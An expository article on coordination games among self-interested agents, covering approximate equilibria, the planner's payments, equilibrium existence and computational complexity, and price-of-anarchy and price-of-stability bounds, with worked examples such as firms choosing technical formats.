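# Approximate equilibria and small payments for coordinating self-interested agents

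## Coordination games and the terms used to judge their outcomes

In a coordination problem, several parties can all gain, but only if their decisions fit together. Drivers gain from keeping to the same side of the road, and people use euros because others use euros. In *Complexity of Efficient Outcomes in Binary-Action Polymatrix Games*, Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues (2023) trace the formal study of such problems to a 1969 work on convention and language, in which the philosopher David Lewis introduced coordination games. Economists later applied these games to technological standards, macroeconomic policy and bank runs. Players left to themselves may settle on a poor outcome, or never settle at all. Computer scientists who study self-interested agents have developed two remedies. They compute an outcome that is almost stable, or they pay some players just enough to stay with the best outcome.

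Firms choosing a technical standard face a problem of this kind. In 2026, companies building AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, could choose from many protocols for connecting agents to tools and services. Branscombe (2026), in *The protocol proliferation problem*, listed MCP from Anthropic, A2A from Google, ACP from IBM and AGNTCY, which began at Cisco, among others. These protocols do partly different jobs, so they are not pure rivals. Still, a firm has a reason to prefer its own protocol because, as Branscombe points out, control over how agents find services also influences which services are easy to find. But the firm also gains from using the protocol everyone else uses.

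Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, describe four ways for an industry to achieve compatibility, which are decentralized adoption, negotiation in a standard-setting organization, following a leader, and converters or the use of several standards at once. These paths differ in their costs and chances of success. Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, found that the benefits of a common standard can trap an industry in an inferior one when information is incomplete, but not when firms have complete information and identical preferences.

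An outside party might help, though often it cannot give orders. One example is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which warned of a "fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption" in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. Under the *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), NIST writes voluntary guidelines, and the National Science Foundation invests in the development and security of open-source agent protocols. Neither activity obliges a firm to adopt anything. The planner in the theory is in much the same position. It can recommend a strategy to each player and promise payments, but it cannot force anyone to comply. Its payments are a more direct incentive than a research grant, because it pays a player only if that player keeps the recommended strategy.

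### The social coordination game

In the simplest coordination games, a player gains only by matching the others. *Approximate Equilibrium and Incentivizing Social Coordination* (Anshelevich and Sekar, 2014) adds a private preference for each player, so that the model also covers a company that ignores a common standard because its proprietary technology is worth more to it.

The game has N players and m strategies, and every player may choose any of the m. By choosing strategy k, player i gets w_i^k, its private taste for k. Each pair of players i and j also has a joint benefit w(i,j), which arises only when the two choose the same strategy. Player i takes the share γ_ij of it and player j takes the share γ_ji, with γ_ij + γ_ji = 1. An outcome s lists one strategy for each player. If player i chooses k in outcome s, its utility is

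u_i(s) = w_i^k + Σ γ_ij·w(i,j),

where the sum runs over every partner j who also chooses k.

Suppose three firms choose between format A, which firm 1 owns, and format B, which is open to all. Firm 1 values A at 6 and B at 1. Firms 2 and 3 each value A at 0 and B at 5. A match between firms 1 and 2 is worth 4, of which firm 1 gets only a quarter. A match between firms 1 and 3 is also worth 4, and a match between firms 2 and 3 is worth 2; these pairs split the benefit equally. Firm 1 then gets:

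- u_1 = 1 + ¼·4 + ½·4 = 4, if all three firms choose B
- u_1 = 6, if firm 1 chooses A and the others choose B

Anshelevich and Sekar measure how unequally pairs share their benefits with the relationship imbalance γ, the largest ratio γ_ij/γ_ji over all pairs. Firm 2 takes three quarters of the benefit from its match with firm 1, so here γ = 3. If every pair split its benefit equally, γ would be 1.

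The formula fits two different situations. One is product adoption, where the strategies are products. Here w_i^k is what product k is worth to customer i if nobody else uses it, and the sum is what i gains from friends or business partners who use it too. Apt, de Keijzer and colleagues (2015), in *Coordination Games on Graphs*, give mobile phone providers, social networks and photo-sharing platforms as examples, and note that a client typically cares only about the subscriptions of certain other people. The social coordination game allows for this, since w(i,j) can be zero for any pair of strangers.

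In group formation, each player's strategy is the group it joins. An employee choosing a project, for example, has a liking w_i^k for the project itself and also gains from each colleague who joins it. The model resembles hedonic games, in which players form coalitions and each cares only about who is in its own. Hedonic games often allow any number of anonymous coalitions, but Anshelevich and Sekar fix the number of groups and give each an identity. They picture each group as having one extra member who can never leave, so a player's liking for the group is its gain from being with that member.

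Under either reading, gains add up partner by partner and utility is not transferable. The first restriction means that a third colleague never makes the other two more productive together. The second means that firm 2, which gains 3 when firm 1 joins it on format B, cannot give firm 1 part of that gain as an inducement.

Related models change some of these assumptions. Apt and colleagues leave out private tastes and count only how many neighbours in a network make the same choice. Rahn and Schäfer (2015), in *Efficient Equilibria in Polymatrix Coordination Games*, keep the tastes but give both partners the same gain from a match, and they let some players have fewer options than others. Restricting options can make a bad outcome stable. Suppose each player gains only from matching and can choose only between a private colour, closed to everyone else, and one common colour. If everyone chooses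 their private colour, everyone gets zero, and a player who switches alone to the common colour still gets zero. In the social coordination game, that player could switch to a neighbour's colour instead, because every strategy is open to every player.

### Welfare, stability and the two prices

The social welfare of an outcome is the sum of all players' utilities, leaving out any payments from the planner:

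u(s) = Σ u_i(s) = (every player's taste for its own choice) + (w(i,j) for every matched pair).

The shares γ_ij drop out because the two shares of any pair add up to 1. The way partners divide a benefit therefore affects whether each of them is willing to stay, but not the social welfare. The optimum, OPT, is the outcome with the highest social welfare, and OPT also stands for that welfare.

The three firms have eight possible outcomes, of which these are the most instructive:

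| Outcome | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on B | 4 | 9 | 8 | 21 |
| Firm 1 on A, firms 2 and 3 on B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| All on A | 9 | 4 | 3 | 16 |

The optimum is for everyone to use B, with OPT = 21, but this outcome does not last. A player's best response is the strategy that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. When its two partners use B, firm 1's best response is to switch to A. It gains 2 by switching, while its partners lose a total of 5.

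A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which every player is already playing a best response. Write u_i(k, s_−i) for what player i would get by choosing k while everyone else keeps to outcome s. Then s is a Nash equilibrium if

u_i(s) ≥ u_i(k, s_−i) for every player i and every strategy k.

When firm 1 uses A and the others use B, no firm can do better by switching alone, so this is an equilibrium. It is also the only one, since firms 2 and 3 prefer B whatever the others do. The definition covers pure strategies, in which each player settles on one strategy rather than choosing at random. Randomizing is hardly realistic for a firm committing to a technology or a company laying cable.

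Two ratios measure how far welfare at equilibrium falls below the optimum. The price of anarchy is OPT divided by the welfare of the worst Nash equilibrium, and the price of stability is OPT divided by the welfare of the best one. For a class of games, researchers take the largest value of each ratio over all instances, where an instance is a particular choice of numbers. The three firms have a single equilibrium, so both ratios equal 21/18, or about 1.17.

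The ratios can also differ widely. Anshelevich and Sekar describe N firms, each with a different favourite location, deciding where to settle. A firm gets 1 for being in its favourite place and 1 more for every other firm that settles where it does. If there are ten firms and all settle in one place, the firm that likes it best gets 10 and the other nine get 9 each, for a total of 91. No firm wants to leave, since it would get at most 1 elsewhere. If each firm instead settles in its own favourite place, total welfare is only 10, but this is also stable, because a firm that moves to join another gives up 1 and gains 1. So the price of stability in this instance is 1 and the price of anarchy is 9.1.

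In the location game, advice is enough, because all ten firms will stay in one place once someone gets them there together. Advice alone does not help the three firms choosing a format, because firm 1 would leave the optimum even if the planner clearly recommended it. Other instances have no Nash equilibrium, so neither ratio is defined.

### Almost stable outcomes

For cases where advice is not enough, Anshelevich and Sekar relax the requirement of stability. An outcome s is an α-approximate equilibrium, for some number α ≥ 1, if no player can multiply its utility by more than α by changing strategy alone:

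u_i(k, s_−i) ≤ α·u_i(s) for every player i and every strategy k.

α is called the stability factor, and α = 1 corresponds to a Nash equilibrium. When all three firms use B, firm 1 could raise its payoff from 4 to 6, a factor of 1.5, by leaving B, while the other two would lose by leaving. This outcome, the optimum, is therefore a 1.5-approximate equilibrium.

A bonus can persuade a player to stay even when it could do 1.5 times as well elsewhere. If the planner pays each player a fraction (α − 1) of its utility on condition that it stays, nobody gains by leaving. Firm 1's bonus would be 0.5 × 4 = 2, which lifts it to the 6 it could get on A. Paying every firm at this rate would cost 10.5, half of the total welfare, although firms 2 and 3 need nothing. A planner who pays only the players with a reason to leave can spend far less. Here a payment of 2 to firm 1 secures an outcome worth 3 more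 than the equilibrium. Anshelevich and Sekar prove a general bound on the total that such selective payments require.

The other answer is that changing strategy is itself costly. A firm that drops a format has to rewrite software and retrain staff, and it will not do so for a small gain. On this reading, α measures inertia, since a player moves only if the improvement exceeds (α − 1) times its current payoff. Rahn and Schäfer similarly describe α as the players' reluctance to deviate. Inertia costs the planner nothing, but it holds players in a bad outcome as firmly as in a good one, so a planner who relies on it still has to get them to a good outcome first.

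Because α is a ratio, it can be a misleading guide to the payments needed to keep players from deviating. A player that could raise its payoff from 100 to 140 has a factor of only 1.4 but would need a payment of 40 to stay. A player that could go from 1 to 3 has a factor of 3 but would need only 2. A player's deviation gain is the amount by which its best response beats its current strategy, and a planner that pays players directly has to match this amount.

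### Where the approach came from

The question of what selfish agents would accept if someone proposed it to them comes from research on network design. *Near-Optimal Network Design with Selfish Agents* (Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2008; first presented in 2003) studied agents who each need to connect certain points and who offer money towards the links between them. It showed that the cost of the socially best network can always be divided so that no agent could cut its own payments by more than a factor of three by acting alone.

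The 2003 version called the ratio between the best equilibrium and the optimum the "optimistic price of anarchy". Schulz and Stier Moses had already studied this ratio in a routing game. The name "price of stability" comes from the first version, in 2004, of *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation* by Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues, an overlapping team. They argued that agents in a network are rarely in anarchy, because an underlying protocol in effect proposes a solution that each agent can accept or defect from. The best a designer can do is to propose the best equilibrium. The price of anarchy suits situations in which nobody proposes a solution. Ten years later, Anshelevich and Sekar applied the same view to coordination games, in which agents gain from matching instead of sharing costs.

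They also assumed full information. The planner needs to know every taste, joint benefit and share to compute an outcome or a payment. In a cost-sharing game that Jain and Vazirani studied, by contrast, each agent's utility is private, and the rules have to make honest reporting a dominant strategy, one at least as good as any other whatever the other agents do. The payments in the social coordination game don't ensure honest reporting. If the planner had to ask firm 1 what format A was worth to it, and firm 1 answered 8 instead of 6, the planner would still conclude that everyone choosing B was optimal, but would pay 4 when 2 would have been enough.

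## When a stable outcome exists, and how hard it is to find

Even a planner who knows every agent's tastes, every joint benefit and how each benefit is shared may find that no equilibrium exists. If one does exist, computing it may take too long to be practical. Conditions that guarantee an equilibrium don't always make it feasible to compute.

### An example with no equilibrium

Anshelevich and Sekar give an example with three players and three strategies, both numbered from 1 to 3 in a cycle, so that 1 follows 3. Player j gets √2 (about 1.41) from strategy j, 1 from strategy j+1 and nothing from the remaining strategy. It gets 1 more if player j+1 chooses the same strategy. Player 1 therefore gains from matching player 2, player 2 from matching player 3, and player 3 from matching player 1, but the other player in each pair gains nothing from the match.

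Call strategy j the home of player j. Player j's best response depends only on whether player j+1 is at home:

- If player j+1 is at home, player j gets 1 + 1 = 2 by joining it, but only √2 at its own home.
- If player j+1 is away, player j gets at least √2 at home and at most 1 anywhere else.

Each player therefore wants to be away when its partner is at home, and at home when its partner is away. In an equilibrium, home and away would have to alternate around a ring of three players, which is impossible because three is odd. So in every outcome, some player j is in the same position as player j+1. If both are at home, player j can raise its payoff from √2 to 2 by switching. If both are away, switching raises its payoff from at most 1 to at least √2. Player j improves by a factor of at least √2 in both cases, so this game has no α-approximate equilibrium with α below √2.

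The value √2 makes the example as unstable as possible. If home were worth an amount a between 1 and 2, a player would improve by a factor of 2/a when joining its partner and by a factor of a when returning home. The smaller of these factors is largest when a = √2. No game with three strategies is more unstable, since an algorithm of Anshelevich and Sekar always finds a √2-approximate equilibrium.

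Suppose everyone starts at home and player 1 joins player 2. This leads to the first row below, and from there exactly one player has an improving move at each step.

| Strategies of players 1, 2, 3 | Payoffs | Next move |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 3 | 2, √2, √2 | Player 2 joins player 3 |
| 2, 3, 3 | 1, 2, √2 | Player 1 returns home |
| 1, 3, 3 | √2, 2, √2 | Player 3 joins player 1 |
| 1, 3, 1 | √2, 1, 2 | Player 2 returns home |
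| 1, 2, 1 | √2, √2, 2 | Player 1 joins player 2 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 2, √2, 1 | Player 3 returns home |

The last move restores the first row, so the players cycle forever. The table also shows a gap in Anshelevich and Sekar's short proof. They argue that unless all three players are on different strategies, someone gets less than √2 and would go home. In the first row nobody gets less than √2, but their conclusion still holds because player 2 can gain by joining player 3.

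### Games with two strategies

If the whole game has only two strategies, an equilibrium always exists, however unequally partners share their gains. Anshelevich and Sekar reach one from any starting outcome in two passes:

1. As long as some player on strategy 1 would gain by switching to strategy 2, let it switch.
2. As long as some player on strategy 2 would gain by switching to strategy 1, let it switch.

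After the first pass, nobody on strategy 1 wants to leave. During the second pass, players move only from 2 to 1, so strategy 1 can only become more attractive and strategy 2 less so. Players on strategy 1, including those who arrive during the pass, therefore have no reason to leave. When the pass ends, nobody on strategy 2 wants to leave either. Each player moves at most once per pass, so N players need at most 2N moves.

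The proof requires only that a player never loses when someone else switches to its strategy. *Coordination Games on Directed Graphs* (Apt, Simon and Wojtczak, 2016) proves that every two-strategy game with this property has an equilibrium. It also shows that the order of moves matters. Suppose three players stand in a ring, have no private tastes, and each gain 1 from matching the player before them. Starting from the choices a, b, b, player 2 copies player 1, and then player 1 copies player 3, which gives b, a, b, the same pattern shifted by one place. The players can repeat this forever, improving at every move, even though everyone choosing a would be stable. The two passes avoid such loops because players switch strategies in only one direction during each pass.

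An equilibrium may not exist even when each player has only two options. Apt and colleagues describe another ring of three players, whose options are {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, c}. A match is worth 2 to one of the partners, and each player gets a bonus of 1 for one of its colours. This game has no equilibrium because three colours are in use overall.

The equilibrium from the two passes has at least half the welfare of the optimum. Anshelevich and Sekar obtain this from a general bound on the price of anarchy, but with two strategies there is a short direct argument. Whatever the others do, each partner of player i is on exactly one of the two strategies. Player i's payoffs from its two options therefore add up to

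u_i(1, s_−i) + u_i(2, s_−i) = w_i^1 + w_i^2 + Σ γ_ij·w(i,j),

where the sum now runs over all partners j. Player i cannot get more than this total in any outcome. At an equilibrium it has the larger of the two payoffs, which is at least half the total. Adding up over all players gives at least half of OPT. Anshelevich and Sekar improve the guarantee to two thirds for games in which partners split equally and the passes start from the optimum.

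### Sharing rules that guarantee an equilibrium

For games with more strategies, Anshelevich and Sekar give a condition on how partners share, which they call the correlated coordination condition. Each player i has a positive weight γ_i, and any two players who gain from matching split the benefit in proportion to their weights:

γ_ij = γ_i/(γ_i + γ_j) and γ_ji = γ_j/(γ_i + γ_j).

The weights can differ by any factor, so the condition doesn't limit the relationship imbalance, but it does require the ratios between players' shares to be consistent. If player 1 takes twice as much as player 2 when they match, and player 2 takes twice as much as player 3, then player 1 must take four times as much as player 3. No set of weights fits the example without an equilibrium, where each player takes everything from its match with the next player around the ring.

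The three firms choosing between formats A and B also violate the condition. Firm 3 splits equally with both of the others, so the three weights would have to be equal, but firm 2 takes three times as much as firm 1 from their match. Weights of 1, 3 and 3 would fit if firm 1 also took only a quarter of the value of its match with firm 3. The firms still have an equilibrium, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

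The proof uses a potential function, a single number for each outcome that rises whenever any player makes an improving move:

Φ(s) = Σ (player i's taste for its own choice)/γ_i + Σ w(i,j)/(γ_i + γ_j).

The first sum runs over all players and the second over all matched pairs. When player i switches, only the terms that involve player i change. Multiplied by γ_i, these terms are exactly player i's utility, because γ_i·w(i,j)/(γ_i + γ_j) is its share of the match with j. It follows that

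change in u_i = γ_i × change in Φ.

Since γ_i is positive, every improving move raises Φ, so no outcome can occur twice. There are only m^N outcomes, so the moves must eventually stop, and they can stop only at an equilibrium. Players can move in any order, unlike in the two-pass method.

When all weights are 1, each matched pair splits its joint benefit equally, and Φ is the sum of players' tastes for their own choices plus half the joint benefit of each matched pair. Social welfare includes the full joint benefits, so moves that raise Φ can still lower welfare.

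Anshelevich and Sekar think the condition is useful to a planner who has no money to offer but has some control over how partners share. The planner can set the shares in proportion to weights and let the players find an equilibrium themselves.

### Finding an equilibrium that is sure to exist

A potential function guarantees that players eventually run out of improving moves, but this may take a long time. A game with a hundred players and three strategies each has about 5 × 10^47 possible outcomes. Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the input size, such as the square or cube of that size.

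The limit on the number of moves depends on the size of the payoffs. Suppose partners split equally and all tastes and joint benefits are whole numbers from 0 to 10. Each improving move then raises Φ by at least ½. With 100 players, Φ cannot exceed 25,750, so the players make at most 51,500 moves. If joint benefits could have 30 digits, the same calculation would give an astronomical limit. *On Finding Pure Nash Equilibria of Discrete Preference Games* (Ishizuka and Kamiyama, 2022) proves a similar bound for a game in which each player has one preferred strategy, all links are equally strong and only an exact match counts. For a fixed strength of preference, best responses reach an equilibrium in a number of steps that grows at most with the square of the number of players.

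For games with large payoffs, the relevant class of problems is PLS (polynomial local search). The goal in a PLS problem is to find a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves, and an algorithm can check all the small changes quickly. Finding an equilibrium in a game with a potential function is usually a PLS problem, where a small change is a move by one player. A PLS problem is PLS-complete if an efficient algorithm for it would yield one for every other PLS problem. Nobody knows of such an algorithm, so researchers treat PLS-complete problems as intractable in the worst case.

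The standard example is the max-cut game, in which each player picks one of two sides and gains the weight of its link to every player on the other side. *Minimum Stable Cut and Treewidth* (Lampis, 2021) reports from earlier work that finding an equilibrium is PLS-complete even if each player has at most five links, but easy if each has at most three or if all weights are small. Researchers often prove that another game is hard by translating the max-cut game into it. *Compensation Design* (2026) uses this method for a compensation game in which each move adds one agent to a set or removes one.

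In a party affiliation game, each player chooses between two parties and wants to be with friends and away from enemies. When the feelings in each pair are mutual, an equilibrium always exists, but finding one is PLS-complete even though each player has only two strategies. The two-pass method fails because a player who joins a party can drive out an enemy who was content there.

Polymatrix coordination games are hard for a related reason. In these games, each pair of partners has a table that gives a payoff for every combination of their choices, and both partners receive the same amount. "Coordination" here means that partners have a common interest, which may be to choose differently. Cai and Daskalakis used negative payoffs to prove that finding an equilibrium is PLS-complete. Rahn and Schäfer point out that the negative payoffs are not essential, since adding a large constant to every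 entry removes them without changing any incentives. This does not work in the social coordination game, where a pair that does not match must get nothing. Apt and colleagues make a similar distinction for their game, in which players only want to match.

*Computational Aspects of Equilibria in Discrete Preference Games* (Lolakapuri, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2019) showed that finding a stable outcome can be hard even if every player wants to be as close as possible to its partners. In the paper's construction, any two different strategies are at distance 1 or 2. Linked players have different pairs of sensible options, so they never match exactly. Their nearest options correspond to opposite sides in the max-cut game, so players who try to be close make the same choices as players who want to differ. The proof depends on these graded distances, so it does not cover the social coordination game,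 where players gain nothing from being close unless they match exactly.

Worst-case results can also be too pessimistic. Lampis notes that local search quickly finds a stable solution to the max-cut game in most practical instances. Smoothed analysis, which measures running time after small random changes to the payoffs, offers one explanation. *Smoothed Efficient Algorithms and Reductions for Network Coordination Games* (2018) gives algorithms that are efficient or nearly efficient by this measure when the number of strategies is fixed.

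A stricter kind of equilibrium can be hard to find even when an ordinary one is easy. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) describes games in which the players can reach an equilibrium in no more moves than there are players. In these games, finding a perfect equilibrium, which also withstands occasional small mistakes by the players, is still as hard as solving the max-cut game.

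Allowing players to randomize does not make the problem easy either. Every finite game has a mixed equilibrium, in which players may choose their actions at random. In 2015, Rahn and Schäfer wrote that finding one in a polymatrix coordination game was unlikely to be hard, though nobody had an efficient algorithm. Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* that the problem is complete for the class CLS, even if each player has only two actions. CLS consists of the problems that lie in both PLS and PPAD. PPAD is the class associated with mixed equilibria in general games. They regard the completeness result as strong evidence that the problem is intractable.

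Their proof starts from the expected value of the potential function. If player i chooses its second action with probability x_i, this value is a polynomial with products such as x_i·x_j but no squares. A mixed equilibrium is a point where no player can raise the polynomial by changing its own probability. Other researchers had already proved that finding such a point is CLS-complete for polynomials with squares. Anagnostides and colleagues replace each square x² with a product x·y, where y is a second copy of x, and add control variables because x and y might differ. If some control variable lies strictly between 0 and 1, the copies attached to it agree and yield a solution to the original problem. If every control variable is 0 or 1, together they encode a local optimum, which also yields a solution.

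This result also relies on payoff tables that can reward players for making different choices, so it does not conflict with the two-pass method, which is efficient for every two-strategy social coordination game.

### Deciding whether an equilibrium exists

Without a potential function, a planner first has to find out whether an equilibrium exists. Apt and colleagues studied this problem on directed graphs, where a link from j to i means that i gains from matching j, but j doesn't necessarily gain from matching i. They proved that deciding whether an equilibrium exists is NP-complete, even if every match is worth 1 and nobody has private tastes. A computer can quickly check whether a given outcome is an equilibrium, but an efficient way to decide whether one exists would also solve thousands of other problems that researchers believe are intractable.

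The proof translates a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a game. The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause gives three alternatives, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". In the game, one player for each variable chooses true or false. Each clause becomes a ring of three players, one for each alternative, who have no equilibrium among themselves. Each of the three can also name the truth value that their alternative requires, and gets 4 if the variable's player has chosen that value. This is more than a player can get in the ring, so that player has no reason to switch, and the other two can then reach stable choices. If all three alternatives are false, the three players have no equilibrium. The game therefore has an equilibrium exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause.

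This construction restricts players' options, but in the social coordination game, a large enough taste for the permitted options has the same effect as banning the others. Deciding whether an equilibrium exists is therefore NP-complete in that game too, if partners can share unequally. Apt and colleagues also extend their result to polymatrix games in which a player gets either 0 or 1 from each partner. Partners' payoffs can differ in these games, so the potential argument for polymatrix coordination games does not apply.

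A stable outcome is easy to find when the links form no cycles. Each player can choose after everyone it gains from has chosen, so nobody has a reason to move again. For a single ring, whether a stable outcome exists and how hard it is to find depend on the payoffs. The table shows results from *Coordination Games on Weighted Directed Graphs* (Apt, Simon and Wojtczak, 2019), where the weight of a link is the payoff for a match and a bonus is a whole-number extra payoff for choosing a particular colour. The moves have to take place in a suitable order.

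| Ring of n players | Moves that suffice |
|---|---|
| Any weights, at most one player with bonuses | 2n − 1 |
| Any bonuses, at most one weight other than 1 | 3n − 1 |
| Any weights, two players with bonuses | 3n |
| Any bonuses, two weights other than 1 | 4n − 1 |
| Three players with bonuses and three weights other than 1 | An equilibrium may not exist |

When all weights are 1 and bonuses are whole numbers, a stable outcome on a ring is easy to find. Unequal bonuses differ by at least 1 and a match adds only 1, so a player always has a best response among the colours with its highest bonus. Once everyone has chosen such a colour, a player can improve only by copying the player before it, and these moves soon run out. In the three-player example, the gap between a player's first and second choices is only about 0.41, so a match can outweigh its preference for the first.

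In a graphical game, a player's payoff can depend in any way on what its neighbours do. *Pure Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games of Bounded Width Revisited* (Lampis and Lu, 2026) cites a proof that deciding whether such a game has a pure Nash equilibrium is NP-complete, even if each player has two strategies and at most three neighbours. The two-pass method does not apply to these games because a player's payoff may fall when a neighbour switches to the same strategy.

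Lampis and Lu also found that a 2015 algorithm, which researchers had accepted as the best available, is flawed. It was supposed to be fast on networks with small treewidth, which measures how far a network is from being a tree. They replaced it with a slower but correct method that still improves on the older algorithms. For two strategies, three neighbours and a treewidth of 5, the main factor in the running time falls from 2^20, about a million, to 2^15, about 33,000.

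Finding the worst equilibrium is harder than finding an arbitrary one. Lampis proved that in the max-cut game, finding the worst one is NP-hard even on trees in which no two players are more than four links apart, provided the weights can be large. But if the planner accepts outcomes in which no player can improve by more than a factor of 1 + ε, for a fixed ε above 0, an efficient algorithm exists for networks of small treewidth. It finds an almost stable outcome whose welfare is no higher than that of the worst exact equilibrium, so the planner knows that every exact equilibrium has at least that much welfare.

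## How far stable outcomes fall short of the best one

An equilibrium's welfare can be far below the optimum. One reason is coordination failure, in which players are stuck in a bad equilibrium although a good one exists, as when each of the ten firms settles in its own favourite place. Anshelevich and Sekar attribute such failures to risk, since a firm that doubts whether the others will join it prefers the safe choice. They cite theoretical and experimental evidence that people settle on inefficient outcomes when better ones are available.

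The other reason is that there may be no good equilibrium. When the three firms choose a format, for example, the only equilibrium is worse than the optimum. The price of stability reflects only this second kind of loss, while the price of anarchy reflects both.

### A minimum for every equilibrium

In a social coordination game with m strategies, every equilibrium has at least 1/m of the optimal welfare. The proof extends the argument for two strategies. If player i picks one of the m strategies at random, each with probability 1/m, while everyone else keeps to outcome s, it matches each partner with probability 1/m. Its expected payoff is therefore T_i/m, where

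T_i = w_i^1 + … + w_i^m + Σ γ_ij·w(i,j),

and the last sum runs over all partners j. As before, no outcome can give player i more than this total. At an equilibrium, player i's strategy is at least as good as each of the m options, so it is also at least as good as their average:

u_i(s) ≥ T_i/m ≥ u_i(s*)/m,

where s* is the optimum. Adding up over all players gives u(s) ≥ OPT/m, so the price of anarchy is at most m. The same steps show that an α-approximate equilibrium has at least 1/(αm) of the optimal welfare.

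A planner can also use the totals T_i to bound the value of any equilibrium from below. For the three firms, the totals are 10, 9 and 8, so every equilibrium is worth at least 27/2 = 13.5. This is a better guarantee than half of OPT (10.5), and the planner can compute it without finding an equilibrium or the optimum.

T_i does not depend on what the other players do, so the bound also covers players who randomize or learn. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a random device picks the outcome, and no player would do better on average by committing in advance to one fixed strategy. Mixed equilibria are a special case. Player i's m fixed strategies have an average payoff of T_i/m, so at least one of them would earn at least that much, and in equilibrium player i must also earn at least T_i/m on average.

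The argument applies to a no-regret learner's average over time. Over many rounds, such a player does about as well as its best fixed strategy would have done, so it averages at least T_i/m per round, minus an error that shrinks as play goes on. This holds even if the other players aren't learning and play never settles down. In the three-player game without an equilibrium, T_i is 2 + √2, or about 3.41, so each no-regret learner averages at least about 1.14 per round in the long run.

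Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2008), in *Regret minimization and the price of total anarchy*, found that in several broad classes of other games, the worst loss with no-regret players is the same as at a Nash equilibrium. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, gave a general method, called a smoothness argument, for extending bounds from equilibria to learned play. Anshelevich and Sekar use a variant in which each player compares its payoff with that of a random strategy.

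Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) criticize such guarantees in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*. They construct no-regret algorithms that end up playing only strictly dominated strategies, which are worse than some alternative whatever the other players do. They also show that the worst equilibria in some congestion games, where players suffer from crowding, are so unstable that learners almost never end up there. The bad equilibrium in the location game is fragile too, because a firm loses nothing by joining another. After it moves, each of the eight firms still alone can raise its payoff from 1 to 2 by joining the pair.

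They also object that the price of anarchy can change when players' incentives do not. If each of the ten firms received an extra 100 wherever it settled, the price of anarchy would fall from 9.1 to 1091/1010, or about 1.08. The firms would behave as before, and their total payoff in the bad equilibrium would still be 81 below the best possible total.

### When every equilibrium is bad

The best equilibrium can be almost as bad as the bound of m allows. Anshelevich and Sekar prove this with a family of games, one of which has ten players and ten strategies. Player 1 gets 100 from strategy 1 and another 100 for each player it matches. The other nine each get 2 from the strategy with their own number, such as strategy 2 for player 2, and 1 from matching player 1. They gain nothing from matching each other.

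| Outcome | Player 1 | Other nine, in total | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on strategy 1 | 1,000 | 9 | 1,009 |
| Everyone on their own strategy | 100 | 18 | 118 |
| As above, but player 1 joins another player | 100 | 19 | 119 |

The total payoff is highest, at 1009, when everyone chooses strategy 1. But each of the other nine players gets at least 2 from its own strategy and at most 1 from any other, so its own strategy is dominant. Player 1 then gets 100 whichever strategy it chooses, either from strategy 1 itself or from matching one other player. This gives ten equilibria, one with a total payoff of 118 and nine with 119, so the price of stability is 1009/119, or about 8.5. If player 1's payoffs were 10,000 instead of 100, the ratio would be 9.98.

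This game satisfies the correlated coordination condition, with a weight of 100 for player 1 and 1 for everyone else. Players who keep making improving moves are therefore sure to reach an equilibrium. That equilibrium will be bad because player 1 takes 100 of the 101 that each match is worth, so the others ignore almost all of the benefit when they decide whether to join. If each pair split the 101 equally, each of the other nine players would get 50.5 from joining player 1 on strategy 1, and the optimum would be stable. Under the original shares, each of them gives up only 1 by staying at the optimum, which suggests that a planner could keep them there with small payments.

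### What equal splitting achieves

When all pairs split equally, the best equilibrium always has more than half of the optimal welfare. More precisely, the price of stability is at most 2 − 1/m. The proof uses the potential function. Write A(s) for the sum of players' tastes for their own choices and P(s) for the joint benefits of all matched pairs. Then

Φ(s) = A(s) + ½P(s) and u(s) = A(s) + P(s) = 2Φ(s) − A(s).

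Start from the optimum s* and let players make improving moves until they reach an equilibrium s. Each move raises Φ, so

u(s) = 2Φ(s) − A(s) ≥ 2Φ(s*) − A(s) = OPT + A(s*) − A(s).

Welfare therefore falls by no more than A(s) − A(s*), the amount by which players end up with choices more to their own taste. This amount is limited because the optimum cannot neglect tastes completely. Suppose everyone chose the strategy with the highest total taste. They would obtain all the joint benefits, plus at least 1/m of what they would get from tastes if each had its favourite. The optimum is at least as good overall and cannot have more joint benefits, so it must also satisfy tastes to at least this extent. Hence A(s*) ≥ A(s)/m, and since A(s) ≤ u(s),

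u(s) ≥ OPT − (1 − 1/m)·A(s) ≥ OPT − (1 − 1/m)·u(s).

Rearranging gives OPT ≤ (2 − 1/m)·u(s). With two strategies the factor is 1.5, which gives the two-pass method its guarantee of two thirds.

To use this result, a planner would have to start from the optimum, and Anshelevich and Sekar show that finding it is NP-hard when there are more than two strategies. But the argument works from any starting point where total taste is at least 1/m of its value in any other outcome. One such starting point, which is easy to find, has everyone choose the most popular strategy. Improving moves from there lead to an equilibrium with more than half of the starting welfare, though not necessarily half of OPT.

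The bound is the best possible, as Anshelevich and Sekar show with games like this one. Four firms each have their own format. Each firm gets 11 from using its own format and nothing from using another's, apart from any benefit of matching. When another firm uses the same format as firm 1, each of the two gets 10 from the match. (Their text gives 10 as the pair's joint benefit, but their totals are correct only if each side gets 10.) The other three firms gain nothing from matching each other.

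The optimum is for all four firms to use the same format, which is worth 11 + 3 × 20 = 71. Suppose they all start on firm 1's format and the other three leave one after another:

| Firms on firm 1's format | Tastes, A | Potential, Φ | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 | 41 | 71 |
| 3 | 22 | 42 | 62 |
| 2 | 33 | 43 | 53 |
| 1 | 44 | 44 | 44 |

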